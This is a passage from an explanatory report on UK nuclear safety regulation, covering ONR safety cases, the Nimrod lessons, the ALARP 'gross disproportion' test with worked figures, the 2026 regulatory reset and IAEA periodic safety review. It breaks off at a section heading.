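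LC23 applies to every limit in the safety case, including those the licensee has not labelled as operating rules. Breaking a limit does not automatically lead to prosecution, since ONR also considers the hazard, how far the licensee lost control and how much it was to blame. Keeping to every limit does not show that the licensee has reduced risk as far as is reasonably practicable, because that is a separate legal test.

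### From early design to an empty site

The licensee has to justify each stage of a plant's life before that stage begins. ONR does not prescribe the stages, but they usually resemble these.

| Stage | What the safety case has to show |
|---|---|
| Early design | The main hazards are known, and a safe plant of this kind is possible in principle |
| Before construction | The detailed design meets its safety objectives |
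| Before operation | The plant as built meets them, and its safety systems work when tested |
| Operation | The limits, maintenance, staffing and training keep the plant safe day to day |
| After operation | The remaining hazards are under control |
| Decommissioning | Each dismantling task is safe |
| After decommissioning | The site can leave the licensing system |

An early case consists largely of promises. Before a pump is built, its designers can only state how reliably it must start and how they intend to prove that it does. At later stages the licensee replaces these promises with evidence, and it has to carry forward any assumption that somebody else must honour. If the designers assumed that workers would inspect a certain weld every two years, the operating case has to include those inspections, and the plant needs enough space around the weld to do them.

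The licensee also updates the case during operation to reflect every modification and what inspections reveal about wear. ONR treats it as a sign of trouble when the case for an old plant still describes the plant as it was when new. The licensee must correct such problems as they arise, and also reassesses the whole case about every ten years.

### Who checks the case

Most of the checking takes place inside the company, in much the same order as for a modification. According to *LC 14*, ONR's inspection guide of January 2026, technical colleagues of the writers first check whether the case identifies the hazards and uses accepted methods. For the more hazardous subjects, people who neither wrote the case nor run the plant then do an independent nuclear safety assessment, and the nuclear safety committee considers the case. Managers give their approval before the activity starts.

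ONR checks a sample of the safety case instead of repeating every calculation, and it concentrates on the parts where an error would matter most. Under LC14 it can demand a copy of any safety case document. Its inspectors also examine the process that produced the case by interviewing the people who wrote and reviewed it and the operators who have to use it. They expect the licensee to treat this process rather like safety equipment, by identifying how it could fail and building in defences.

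ONR examines only samples of a safety case, so there may be large parts that nobody outside the company ever reads closely. This makes the independent assessors and the committee important, but they are effective only if managers give them enough time and accept unwelcome findings.

### Why the licensee owns it

The licensee owns the safety case because the law places the duty to operate safely on the licensee. *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management* (Kelly, 2003) described a wider shift in Europe towards this arrangement and away from detailed codes.

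Besides Robens's point that the people who do the work know it best, there are practical reasons for the licensee to write the case. If ONR wrote it, ONR would later have to judge its own work, and the licensee could blame ONR for any mistake. The licensee may hire contractors to write the case, but it must understand the assumptions and limits well enough to challenge what they produce. ONR also expects operators and maintenance workers to help prepare the case, so that it describes the work as people really do it.

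One danger is that the licensee has a financial interest in what its safety case concludes. A utility that needs to restart a reactor wants its engineers to find that the reactor is safe. Another danger is that the company writes mainly to please the regulator. One company told the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce that it had rejected a modular manufacturing method that could have saved substantial time and money, partly because it believed the regulator would not like it, but the regulator told the Taskforce that nobody had asked it about the method.

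### The Nimrod safety case

The best-known failure of a safety case involved a Royal Air Force Nimrod, XV230, which caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, shortly after refuelling in mid-air. All 14 people on board died. A military board of inquiry found that leaking fuel had touched a hot-air pipe, The Independent reported.

The Nimrod's manufacturer, BAE Systems, drew up the aircraft's safety case with a Ministry of Defence project team between 2001 and 2005. QinetiQ was the independent adviser, and the work cost more than £400,000. Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the official review, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and concluded that a careful one would have found the fire risk and prevented the loss (Haddon-Cave, 2009, *The Nimrod Review*).

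One cause was a widely held belief among those involved that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, as Haddon-Cave wrote in a passage quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. They treated the safety case as a record of something they thought they already knew. The people who flew and repaired the aircraft had little part in the safety case. Operators at RAF Kinloss did not know that the original existed, and staff could read it in full only at one computer terminal at a BAE site.

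On paper, the Nimrod arrangements included the main safeguards that ONR relies on: a responsible owner, expert authors and an independent adviser. The safety case failed because none of these people examined the danger closely enough. Haddon-Cave still wanted to keep safety cases, but proposed renaming them "risk cases" and making them shorter and easier to use.

He also recommended an article of 2008 by Tim Kelly, a safety engineer at the University of York, as compulsory reading. ONR reproduces Kelly's seven traps for its own inspectors:

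- In an "apologetic" safety case, the authors explain away a known defect because redesign would cost too much.
- A document-centred company treats the finished document as the goal and forgets the argument.
- Some authors approximate the truth, for example by claiming that they have dealt with every hazard when their own records are less tidy.
- Others follow a routine format and supply a mass of detail that never adds up to an argument.
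- Staff put the finished case on a shelf and never open it again.
- A company has people who can write a safety case but too few who can take one apart.
- Readers trust an argument because its diagram looks impressive.

The last trap is notable because Kelly had helped to develop one of the standard ways of drawing these diagrams.

ONR's own list of what makes a safety case adequate includes many of the same points. The case should be accurate, usable, complete, evidential, robust, integrated, balanced, forward-thinking and implementable. ONR also lists symptoms of failure for each quality. A case that lacks balance, for instance, may reflect a "good news culture" in which authors play down their doubts or defer simple improvements by putting them in an action plan with no firm dates.

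### Leveson's objection

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that safety cases have problems beyond poor workmanship. Her main worry is confirmation bias, the tendency to notice evidence that supports what one already believes. If a company asks its engineers to show that a system is safe, they will look for reasons to think so, and may give too little weight to signs that it is not. She would rather have them look for ways it could be dangerous. She also objects to starting assurance after the design is finished, when changes are expensive.

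The Nimrod safety case fits this description closely, and other writers share the concern. Hobbs (2015) wrote in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* that researchers had shown it to be extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a safety case free of confirmation bias. The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* describes a "paperwork culture" in which employees write elaborate arguments that a system is safe but do little to make it safe.

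Peter Wilkinson, a former British offshore safety regulator, replied in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* that challenge by a strong regulator is the remedy for confirmation bias, and that Leveson had largely ignored it. He added that prescriptive rules rest on a similar leap, from "we followed the rules" to "we are safe". Leveson had compared safety cases unfavourably with the US Navy's rules for its nuclear submarines. Wilkinson thought the comparison was of little use because the Navy runs a few classes of similar vessels, while nearly every offshore platform is different. He found no source for her statement that industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, had much higher accident rates. Wilkinson was defending his own work, since he had helped to build the British and Australian offshore regimes, but the burden of proof for the claim about accident rates was on Leveson.

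His faith in the regulator is harder to assess. *U.K. Offshore Safety Regime Raises New Challenges*, in Oil & Gas Journal, reports that by November 1995 the Health and Safety Executive had assessed 225 safety cases for existing offshore installations and refused none, which could suggest weak scrutiny. But the Executive accepted many of them only after operators committed to major improvements, which suggests that inspectors bargained hard before deciding.

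Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020), safety researchers at the University of York, took a position between the two in *Safety Cases*. They rejected the idea that companies write safety cases only at the end of development, but accepted that confirmation bias is a credible risk. ONR's current guidance partly addresses both points: the case should develop in step with the design, and its writers should identify its weaknesses themselves. Some specialists would go further and have engineers write a "counter-case" arguing that the system is unsafe, then try to refute it.

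### Do safety cases reduce accidents?

Most of the available measurements come from offshore oil and gas. Britain introduced safety cases there in 1992, after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. An early official evaluation estimated that the average worker's risk had fallen by about 70 per cent. That figure came from a sample of estimates by the operating companies, which had an incentive to report low risks, rather than from accident counts. HSE estimated that complying had cost the industry between £1.2 billion and £1.4 billion by the end of 1995.

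*What Difference has the Cullen Report made?*, by the economists Acheampong, Phimister and Kemp, found that oil and gas leaks, which can lead to explosions, fell by about 3.2 per cent a year between 1995 and 2011, after allowing for the age, type and location of each installation. They attributed this partly to the safety case regime. But their data began after the regime did and included no comparison group, so better technology could have produced the same decline. The trend was also no longer statistically significant when they added the oil price to the model. The price rose over much of the same period, so the two effects are difficult to separate.

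In a University of Hull thesis, *The effectiveness of non-regulated HSE cases in the drilling industry*, Ali (2019) compared incidents on six drilling rigs before and after their owner introduced safety cases, and also against a control group. The safety cases did not reduce major accident risks or other incidents. Most of the 42 supervisors who answered a questionnaire thought the safety cases were necessary, but did not regard them as the most effective tool for preventing major accidents. Major accidents are so rare that six rigs are too few to settle whether safety cases help prevent them. The company had also adopted the safety cases voluntarily, with no regulator to challenge them, so the result is stronger evidence against voluntary, unregulated safety cases than against the British system.

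A more modest benefit has better support. A 2003 review by the consultancy Vectra, which Wilkinson quotes, found good evidence that the offshore rules had improved how companies identified and controlled hazards. Some companies had examined their operations in such a structured way for the first time. Views were mixed on whether the rules had improved safety culture.

Habli and colleagues judged the overall evidence for the value of safety cases to be "poor". They said it is likely to remain thin because companies rarely publish their cases and no company will pay to make the same system safe twice by different methods. Most other ways of assuring safety also lack good evidence. Nuclear regulators therefore rely on the reasoning behind safety cases and long experience of using them, rather than on a measured reduction in accidents.

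### The 2026 reset

In 2025 the Taskforce found that safety cases had become longer, more technical and harder to use, and that together with environmental and planning documents they often ran to tens of thousands of pages. It blamed companies that add detail to avoid argument with the regulator, and a "consultancy ecosystem that thrives on complexity". It feared that the detail was hiding the main dangers. Haddon-Cave had said much the same about the Nimrod safety case, so there is a safety reason for shorter documents as well as a financial one.

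The Taskforce recommended a "reset" by March 2026, to shorten safety cases and return them to their original purpose of helping the licensee run its plant. ONR's main response came in June. According to its *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication*, ONR replaced TAG-051 on safety cases and TAG-050 on periodic safety reviews with a single guide, TAG-001. ONR removed much repetition but did not fundamentally change the standards it expects.

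A shorter guide for inspectors does not by itself make licensees write shorter safety cases. Mike Finnerty, the chief nuclear inspector, told S&P Global that the reset would need a change of mindset among regulators and industry. A company that has always added another appendix as a precaution will probably keep doing so until it sees ONR accept a shorter case. It also can't cut too much, because independent reviewers need the evidence. ONR's preferred structure is a compromise, with a short, readable report at the top and the supporting detail underneath.

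The one new subject in TAG-001 is artificial intelligence. A licensee that makes significant use of AI to draft text, assemble arguments or carry out safety analysis should disclose where and how it has done so. It must also apply enough oversight to ensure the material is fit for purpose. ONR describes these as initial expectations, pending the revision of its Safety Assessment Principles. The Taskforce wanted the industry to make much more use of AI as a tool for safety experts. AI could speed up drafting, but it could also make it easier for a company to produce a long, fluent safety case that none of its staff fully understand.

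## The test of what is reasonably practicable

A safety case must show that a plant will stay within its limits and that the licensee has reduced risk "so far as is reasonably practicable", in the words of the 1974 Act. Engineers and inspectors usually say "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means much the same. Parliament never defined the Act's phrase, so its meaning comes from the courts, mainly from a judgment about a death in a coal mine.

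### Edwards v National Coal Board

A miner named Edwards died when part of an underground roadway with no timber supports collapsed on him. The law required mine owners to make such roads secure unless doing so was not reasonably practicable, and the Coal Board argued that it could not prop up every road in every mine. In 1949 the Court of Appeal ruled in favour of his widow.

In *Edwards*, Lord Justice Asquith said the employer must weigh the risk against the sacrifice, in money, time or trouble, needed to avert it. The employer may refuse a safety measure only if there is a "gross disproportion" between them, with the risk insignificant compared to the sacrifice. It must make this assessment before any accident happens, and it bears the burden of proof. A measure whose costs somewhat exceed its benefits would fail an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, but *Edwards* still requires it.

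ONR's *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, a guide for inspectors from October 2025, reduces the test to two questions: what more could the licensee do, and why shouldn't it? The licensee may count the price of equipment, the cost of training and the profit it loses while the plant is shut down. If engineers can do the work during a planned shutdown, lost profit counts only for the days the work adds. The licensee's ability to pay doesn't count, because ONR holds a small isotope maker and a large power company to the same standard. ONR also believes it has no lawful authority to weigh national concerns such as "keeping the lights on".

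The law is unsettled on whether the disproportion must be "gross". The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce pointed out that courts in early cases asked only whether precautions were "disproportionate", not whether they were grossly so. In a 2011 case about hearing loss among knitting workers, Lord Mance, a Supreme Court judge, called gross disproportion "an unjustified gloss on the statutory wording". Lawyers disagree about whether his remark is binding, and ONR still uses the stricter test of gross disproportion.

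### How much risk people will tolerate

*Edwards* covers how a company should weigh one safety measure, but not how dangerous a plant may be overall. Sir Frank Layfield, who led the public inquiry into Sizewell B, recommended in 1987 that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) publish guidelines on this. HSE responded with its *tolerability of risk* framework, which it extended to all industries in 2001 in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*.

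The framework sorts risks into three regions. Society will not normally accept a risk in the "unacceptable" region, whatever the benefits. It will live with a "tolerable" risk to secure some benefit, provided the risk is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). A "broadly acceptable" risk is similar to the risks people take every day without much thought, such as crossing the road.

ONR's Safety Assessment Principles (SAPs) turn these regions into nine numerical targets for nuclear sites. Each has a *basic safety level*, above which ONR regards the risk as unacceptable, and a *basic safety objective*, below which it regards the risk as broadly acceptable. The table gives HSE's two general boundaries and some of the targets in the 2014 edition of the SAPs, with doses in millisieverts (mSv).

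| Measure | Unacceptable above | Broadly acceptable below | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| A worker's yearly risk of death | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million | HSE guidance |
| A member of the public's yearly risk of death | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 million | HSE guidance |
| Yearly dose to a radiation worker | 20 mSv | 1 mSv | 20 mSv is a legal limit |
| Yearly dose to other staff on the site | 2 mSv | 0.1 mSv | ONR guidance |
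| Yearly dose to a person off the site | 1 mSv | 0.02 mSv | 1 mSv is a legal limit |
| Yearly risk of death from site accidents, for a person off the site | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 million | ONR guidance |
| Yearly chance of an accident that kills 100 people or more | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million | ONR guidance |

Of the basic safety levels, only the two dose limits are law, under the Ionising Radiations Regulations 2017. A licensee that exceeds any other level does not automatically commit an offence, but ONR will consider shutting the plant down. The licensee can keep operating the plant only if it has no reasonably practicable way to reduce the risk in the short term and has a clear plan to reduce it as soon as it can.

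The figure of 0.02 mSv comes from the *linear no-threshold* model, in which the risk of fatal cancer rises in proportion to dose, however small the dose. Radiation protection specialists generally assume this model, with a risk of about 5 per cent per sievert. Dividing HSE's 1 in 1 million by 5 per cent per sievert gives 0.00002 sieverts, or 0.02 mSv. By the same calculation, a worker who receives the legal limit of 20 mSv in a year runs an added risk of about 1 in 1,000, which is HSE's upper boundary for workers.

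Tolerability and ALARP are separate tests. An old waste store might pose an unacceptable risk even though its owner is doing everything reasonably practicable. The owner of a modern laboratory might break the law by refusing a cheap improvement, even if the laboratory's risk is well inside the broadly acceptable region. In practice, ONR would concentrate on the waste store and would not usually press the laboratory's owner to do more.

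### Why good practice comes before calculation

Most ALARP decisions involve no arithmetic. If engineers have dealt with the same hazard many times, they know which controls are worth having, and a licensee that adopts them will normally satisfy the law. ONR calls these controls *relevant good practice*, which can include equipment, training, maintenance intervals and methods of analysis.

Good practice need only reduce the risk to ALARP, so ONR tells inspectors that they should not normally consider best practice. Good practice is "relevant" if it suits the plant in question. Codes of practice that a regulator has formally approved under statute carry the most weight in court, followed by published regulatory guidance, other written standards, and an industry's unwritten practices.

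A licensee that departs from relevant good practice may have to prove to ONR that its own approach reduces risk as much. ONR does not let a licensee use cost-benefit analysis to reject good practice unless the alternative is demonstrably as good or better. This rule matters because an established standard is much harder to dismiss than an estimate of accident probability. The company that does the analysis also pays for the upgrade, and the probability of a rare accident is so uncertain that a motivated analyst could often find a defensible figure that makes the upgrade look too expensive.

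Good practice is less helpful for a new kind of plant and serves only as a starting point, because nobody has dealt with the same hazard before. ONR expects the licensee to list the options, including partial measures and combinations, and begin with the safest. The licensee should prefer removing a hazard to reducing it, and reducing it to controlling it. For example, it might replace a flammable hydraulic fluid with one that cannot burn before it considers sprinklers. The licensee moves to a less safe option only when it can show that the safer one is not reasonably practicable.

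### A worked calculation

Suppose good practice does not settle the matter, and a proposed upgrade would cut the yearly risk of death for 50 people from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000. The plant has 20 years left to run. Each person's yearly risk would fall by 9 in 100,000. Across 50 people and 20 years, the upgrade would therefore prevent an average of 0.09 deaths.

The next step is to put a price on that benefit. The Department for Transport's value for preventing one road death, which other departments have also used, has been a little over £2 million in recent years. The figure mainly reflects what people say they would pay for small reductions in their own risk. Rounding it to £2 million, preventing 0.09 deaths is worth £180,000.

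The analyst then multiplies by a factor to allow for gross disproportion. No court has set this factor, but ONR refers its inspectors to figures that John Locke, a former head of HSE, suggested at the Sizewell B inquiry: up to 3 for risks to workers, and for risks to the public, about 2 when the risk is low and about 10 when it is high. The Taskforce described a slightly different practice, in which the factor falls from 10 at the basic safety level to 1 at the objective.

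| Factor | Highest cost the licensee must accept, 20 years left | Highest cost, 5 years left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | £180,000 | £45,000 |
| 2 | £360,000 | £90,000 |
| 3 | £540,000 | £135,000 |
| 10 | £1.8 million | £450,000 |

If the 50 people are workers, the licensee could argue for refusing the upgrade once it costs more than £540,000. If they are neighbours, their risk starts at HSE's upper boundary for the public, so a factor of 10 is appropriate and the threshold rises to £1.8 million. A £1 million upgrade would therefore be compulsory if it protected neighbours but not if it protected workers, although it would save the same number of lives.

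Other assumptions can matter as much as the factor. If the true starting risk is 1 in 5,000, the upgrade prevents 0.19 deaths and every figure in the table more than doubles. HSE has also used twice the normal value for preventing a death when the cause is cancer, which people particularly dread, and most deaths from low doses of radiation would be from cancer. Discounting, which gives less weight to benefits in later years, would lower the figures.

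Off-site damage can outweigh all of this. Suppose the whole risk comes from a single accident that would kill all 50 people and cost £1 billion to clean up. The upgrade would reduce the chance of that accident over 20 years by 0.18 percentage points, which is worth another £1.8 million before applying any factor. The total benefit is then 11 times the benefit from the lives alone. For a reactor accident that could force a town to evacuate, the value assigned to a life may have little effect on the answer.

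ONR does not accept a calculation of this kind as the whole argument. It expects the licensee to argue mainly in words, to test how much the result depends on uncertain inputs, and never to use the calculation to justify an intolerable risk or poor engineering.

### Plants that cannot meet modern standards

Many British nuclear buildings have designs that predate today's standards. When a licensee reviews or upgrades such a building, ONR expects it to compare the building with current good practice. The licensee must then make each possible improvement the comparison identifies, unless the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the safety benefit.

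Upgrades often cost more in an older plant. Designers can cheaply separate two sets of safety cables on a drawing, but separating them in a finished building could mean cutting through thick concrete where workers would receive a radiation dose. The benefit is also smaller in an older plant, because fewer years remain in which the upgrade could prevent an accident. In the example above, the threshold for workers falls from £540,000 to £135,000 if the plant will close in five years. A licensee that cannot justify the full modern solution still has to consider a cheaper partial one, such as fire-resistant wrapping around one set of cables.

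An owner could use this reasoning to avoid paying for an upgrade to a plant that is about to close, then decide to keep the plant open. ONR therefore accepts the argument only if the closing date is irrevocably fixed, typically no more than ten years ahead. The remaining life must also be short compared with the design life, and the risk must stay below the basic safety levels. The fixed date matters in Britain because EDF has repeatedly extended the lives of its advanced gas-cooled reactors.

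Cleaning up an old site can temporarily raise the risk. Retrieving waste from a leaking silo, for instance, may be more dangerous this year than leaving it alone, but the silo will keep deteriorating. ONR expects the licensee to compare both options over the long term, and typically rejects delay if the main reason is that future spending looks cheaper in today's money.

### The charge of excessive caution

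The Taskforce argued that regulators and companies had applied ALARP so cautiously that they were spending large sums for almost no benefit. It did not object to the idea of ALARP itself.

Its main example was the objective of 0.02 mSv for people off the site. A transatlantic flight gives a passenger about 0.08 mSv, four times as much. People in Cornwall, where the ground releases more radon gas, receive about 8.3 mSv a year, roughly three times the national average. Licensees in Canada and Japan typically plan for public doses of between 0.1 and 0.3 mSv. The nuclear inspectorate, then part of HSE, had also tightened the dose objectives in 2006 because average doses in the industry had fallen, although estimates of the harm from radiation had hardly changed.

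The Taskforce found a similar ratchet in relevant good practice. When Hitachi-GE submitted its boiling water reactor for assessment in Britain, some ONR inspectors cited a 30-centimetre lifting limit at Sizewell B, a different type of reactor. One way to meet their concerns would have required a 230-metre ramp. ONR accepted the original design after considerable delay and expense. Hitachi-GE also added costly air filters that, according to the Taskforce, cut emissions by the equivalent of one ten-thousandth of the legal dose limit.

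The test in *Edwards* would not have required those filters. If the limit in question was the 1 mSv limit for the public, the reduction in risk under the linear model is about 1 in 200 million a year for each person exposed. Even with a disproportion factor of 10, that would justify spending only about 10 pence per person per year. The filters are therefore better evidence that companies and regulators fail to weigh costs against benefits than that the legal test is too strict. The Taskforce noted that companies rarely quantify this comparison, and often add a safety feature because they expect an argument with the regulator to cost more. The Atomic Weapons Establishment saved about £94 million and nine months when it argued over earthquake protection for a new building.

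Defenders of the present approach reply that the objectives are not binding and only guide inspectors on when to stop asking for more. The Taskforce answered that ONR also described them as reflecting "modern standards and expectations", so companies design to meet them. The Taskforce's argument is stronger, because companies have an incentive to follow ONR's guidance exactly.

The defence of the "grossly disproportionate" test is stronger for accidents than for routine doses. Routine doses are easy to measure, and nobody disputes that 0.02 mSv is tiny. Nobody can measure the yearly chance of a core melting in the same way, and analysts may leave out the combination of failures that eventually causes the accident. A test that favours safety gives some protection against such errors, and against optimism from a company that wants to save money. The Taskforce's best evidence concerns small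 routine doses, and the Taskforce accepted that some of the other targets reflect the potential for large accidents. It still wanted ministers to replace "grossly disproportionate" with "proportionate" for every kind of risk.

It also proposed that ministers direct ONR to treat any broadly acceptable risk as ALARP unless there are strong and compelling reasons not to. This would make decisions quicker and more predictable, but it would also weaken the duty to make cheap improvements to plants that are already fairly safe.

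### What the government and ONR have changed

The UK government was more cautious in March 2026. It promised an expert panel to define what the regions of tolerability mean for nuclear sites and to consider the proposed direction to ONR. The panel could not reconsider the linear no-threshold model, the legal dose limits or HSE's general framework. Ministers asked it to report by June, but there was no sign of a published report in early December.

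Ministers said they would define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation, which could leave the *Edwards* test largely intact. The Taskforce had wanted to replace it. Ministers planned to consult by summer 2026 and settle the changes by the end of the year, and they promised not to reduce protection for workers or the public. *Edwards* continues to apply until new legislation takes effect.

The government also tried to change attitudes to risk. Rachel Reeves, then Chancellor, asked companies and regulators to examine whether the people who manage risk had the power to make proportionate judgements, World Nuclear News reported. According to evidence to a committee of MPs, published by UK Parliament, organisations were to explain how they would increase their "risk appetite within the law". nuclear-news' *UK nuclear industry leaders unite in response to Chancellor's call for sector-wide culture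 reset* (2026) reports that twelve companies and public bodies sent a joint reply in November through a new forum of chief executives. ONR leads the forum. That may help settle technical disputes early, but it also means the regulator is campaigning against excessive caution alongside companies whose caution it has to judge.

ONR has gone furthest in revising its own guidance. Wangmo noted that by early October it had published a policy stating that relevant good practice is a regulatory concept and not a legal requirement. Its draft of the new SAPs, explained in a July consultation document (ONR, 2026), replaces basic safety objectives with *regulatory focus levels*. Inspectors should not seek further improvements once a plant meets these levels, and licensees need not treat them as targets. The draft also raises several of the numbers.

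| Dose | 2014 objective | Proposed focus level |
|---|---|---|
| Staff on the site who do not work with radiation, per year | 0.1 mSv | 0.5 mSv |
| People off the site, per year | 0.02 mSv | 0.1 mSv |
| People on the site, from a design basis fault | 0.1 mSv | 0.5 mSv |
| People off the site, from a design basis fault | 0.01 mSv | 0.1 mSv |

Under the linear model, a yearly dose of 0.1 mSv carries a risk of about 1 in 200,000, five times HSE's boundary for a broadly acceptable risk. The government has kept both the model and the boundary, so the new figure can no longer be derived from them. ONR justified it on practical grounds, including the doses people could receive near existing and modern plants and how accurately instruments can measure those doses. The proposed level is still a tenth of the legal limit and at the bottom of the range used by Canadian and Japanese licensees. The change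 is therefore defensible, but ONR has not yet explained why it would stop pressing for improvements while the risk is still above the boundary in HSE's general guidance.

The expert panel could supply that explanation, and ONR said it would update its risk framework once it had the panel's findings. ONR had still not published the final SAPs in early December, the month they were due. If the panel reports too late for that edition, ONR may have to revise it again, which it has said it is open to doing. The 2014 figures remain in force until the final text appears.

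## The international method for periodic safety review

ONR's revised principles will apply to old plants as well as new ones. Most countries with nuclear power compare old plants with current standards through a *periodic safety review* (PSR), in which the operator reassesses the whole plant and its safety case, usually every ten years. The common method comes from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body that publishes nuclear safety standards.

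### Changes that nobody adds up

Between reviews, operators justify modifications, investigate incidents and inspect equipment, but each check starts from one event or proposal. The German reactor safety organisation GRS explains in *DS535*, its introduction to the draft international guide of that name, that these checks typically leave out the combined effect of ageing, modifications, new standards and new science.

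Suppose engineers connect an extra pump to a plant's emergency electricity supply one year, new computers three years later and air conditioning after that. The engineers justify each small addition properly, but no single addition gives anyone a reason to work out the total load on the emergency generator.

A plant can also become outdated even if nothing on the site changes. Seismologists may raise their estimate of the worst local earthquake, a nearby town may spread towards the plant, or the only maker of a spare part may close.

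### From a 1991 conference to SSG-25

In 1990 countries dealt with this problem in very different ways. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency surveyed 13 countries with a total of 357 reactors. Belgium and the Netherlands required a full review every ten years. Japan regarded its annual inspections as a kind of periodic review. Britain had decided to require major reviews but was still discussing the interval between them.

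The following year an IAEA conference considered what to do about plants that met only earlier standards. The agency published its first guide to periodic reviews in 1994. According to the IAEA's *Generic safety issues for nuclear power plants with light water reactors* (1998), this work drew on national programmes in Britain, Belgium, France, Spain and Sweden, and on an American programme that had re-examined selected plants.

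The IAEA's guide to periodic safety review grew from 52 pages in its second edition, *Periodic Safety Review of Nuclear Power Plants* (2003), to 106 in its third, *Periodic Safety Review for Nuclear Power Plants* (2013). Specialists call the third edition SSG-25, after its number among the IAEA's specific safety guides.

The IAEA is revising SSG-25 under the project number DS535. Countries commented on the plan in spring 2022 and had until 28 November 2025 to comment on the draft, *Periodic Safety Review of Nuclear Power Plants*. In March 2026 the IAEA was still working through their comments. Its committees still had to review the text again, and its standards commission had to endorse it. SSG-25 remains the current guide until the IAEA publishes the new one.

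The draft keeps the basic method and extends it to more of a plant's life. It has a section on reviewing plants that are being dismantled, though in 2013 the IAEA doubted that periodic reviews suited them. Sweden wanted the ten-year cycle to continue until dismantling ends, but the IAEA kept this optional because some countries have other arrangements. The draft also has much more on running a plant beyond its planned life, and tells operators to consider climate change.

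Some additions are meant for small modular reactors, which a company might install in groups on one site. If the company replaces an entire reactor module at intervals, it should still schedule its reviews by the calendar, not by the replacements. It should preferably review identical modules together.

Britain asked the IAEA to describe the review as "proportionate" as well as "comprehensive", so that sites with lower risks could do less. The IAEA agreed, and the draft now uses both words.

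### Four objectives and fourteen factors

Under SSG-25, the operator has to establish four things:

- whether its equipment and arrangements will keep the plant safe until the next review, or until closure if that comes sooner
- how far the plant meets current standards and practices
- which improvements to make, and by when
- whether the safety documents are still valid.

The second objective distinguishes a periodic review from an ordinary compliance check, because a plant can meet every condition of its licence and still fall well short of what a regulator would expect of a new plant.

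The work is too large for one team, so the IAEA divides it into 14 *safety factors* in five groups.

| Group | Safety factors | Question for the reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| The plant | 1. Plant design; 2. Actual condition of equipment; 3. Equipment qualification; 4. Ageing | Is the hardware good enough, and will it stay so? |
| Safety analysis | 5. Deterministic safety analysis; 6. Probabilistic safety assessment; 7. Hazard analysis | Do the calculations still describe this plant and the dangers it faces? |
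| Performance and experience | 8. Safety performance; 9. Experience from other plants, and research | What can the operator learn from its own record and from others? |
| Management | 10. Organisation, management system and safety culture; 11. Procedures; 12. Human factors; 13. Emergency planning | Can the people and their procedures keep the plant safe, even in an emergency? |
| Environment | 14. Radiological impact on the environment | Does the operator know what the plant releases, and control it? |

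Equipment qualification means proof that a device will work in accident conditions, such as hot steam or intense radiation. Deterministic safety analysis includes the design basis analysis that British safety cases contain. Radiation protection has no factor of its own because it is part of most of the others.

In 2013 the IAEA noted that operators generally left security out of the review because the details are confidential. The draft tells them to examine at least the points where security and safety affect each other. For example, a locked door that keeps out intruders might also delay a worker who has to reach a valve in an emergency.

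Operators may divide the work differently if they still cover everything. They may also hire outsiders, but the operator remains responsible for the result. The IAEA thinks outsiders are particularly useful for reviewing safety culture and human factors, because staff may find it hard to judge their own organisation impartially.

### One finding, from discovery to decision

Before the review starts, the operator and the regulator agree on a *basis document* that sets the scope, the standards for comparison and a cut-off date. Reviewers disregard any standard that appears after that date, since otherwise they might never finish. Several teams then work in parallel. The IAEA expects the whole process to take no more than three years, and usually less after the first review. The first review can be slow at an older plant, where the drawings may not match the plant itself.

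To see how a finding moves through the process, consider the growing electrical load. Suppose the emergency generator can deliver 5,000 kilowatts, and years of small additions have raised the load from 4,200 to 4,700. The plant design team discovers this when it adds up the modifications. The generator can still carry the load, but suppose current standards require a margin of 10 per cent, which would limit the load to 4,500. The IAEA calls a gap like this a *deviation*, while in Britain it is called a *shortfall*.

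The team then judges how much the deviation matters. It works out which accidents would require the generator, what would happen if the generator failed, and how much the missing margin adds to the plant's overall risk. The IAEA advises operators not to base this judgement on numbers alone. In this case the generator still works, so the deviation looks modest.

The operator then puts each deviation into one of three classes. If an improvement is necessary, the operator ranks it by its importance to safety. If an improvement is possible but unnecessary, it records its reasons and closes the matter. If no improvement is reasonably practicable, it records why and looks again later, in case somebody has found a solution. An operator can save money by overusing the last two classes, so it has to justify its choices and seek the regulator's agreement.

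Meanwhile, the team that examined the condition of the equipment found that wear had cut the same generator's output by 3 per cent. EPRI's *PSR Safety Factors* lists more inspections, further analysis or replacement as possible responses to a worn component. The hazards team found that hotter summers could cut the generator's output by another 4 per cent.

In the *global assessment*, a mixed team, including people who took no part in the earlier reviews, considers all the findings together. None of the three earlier teams had found the generator inadequate. Wear alone would leave it with 4,850 kilowatts and heat alone with 4,800, either of which is enough for a load of 4,700. Wear and heat together would leave about 4,660, so the generator could not carry its load on a hot day.

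The IAEA also lets an operator offset a weakness with a strength. In its example, a plant has no automatic protection against a slow and very unlikely fault, but its staff have good procedures for dealing with the fault by hand. Relying on manual procedures would be a poor solution for the generator, which has to take up its load soon after the normal supply fails. The operator could instead disconnect the air conditioning as an interim measure and install a larger generator later.

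Offsetting also needs care because the IAEA defines a strength as practice "equivalent to good practices", although elsewhere it reserves the word for practice that exceeds current standards. Under the looser definition, an operator could excuse a weakness by pointing to something it should be doing anyway.

The operator puts the new generator and all the other improvements into a single plan, each with a date and the money and staff to carry it out. It may use cost-benefit analysis to set priorities. The regulator examines the findings and the plan, sometimes with calculations of its own, and they agree on a final version. The operator should finish most of the work long before the next review. It has to deal with any urgent danger without waiting for the plan, and if the risk is unacceptable, it has to stop the activity until it has made the plant safe.

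### Why ten years?

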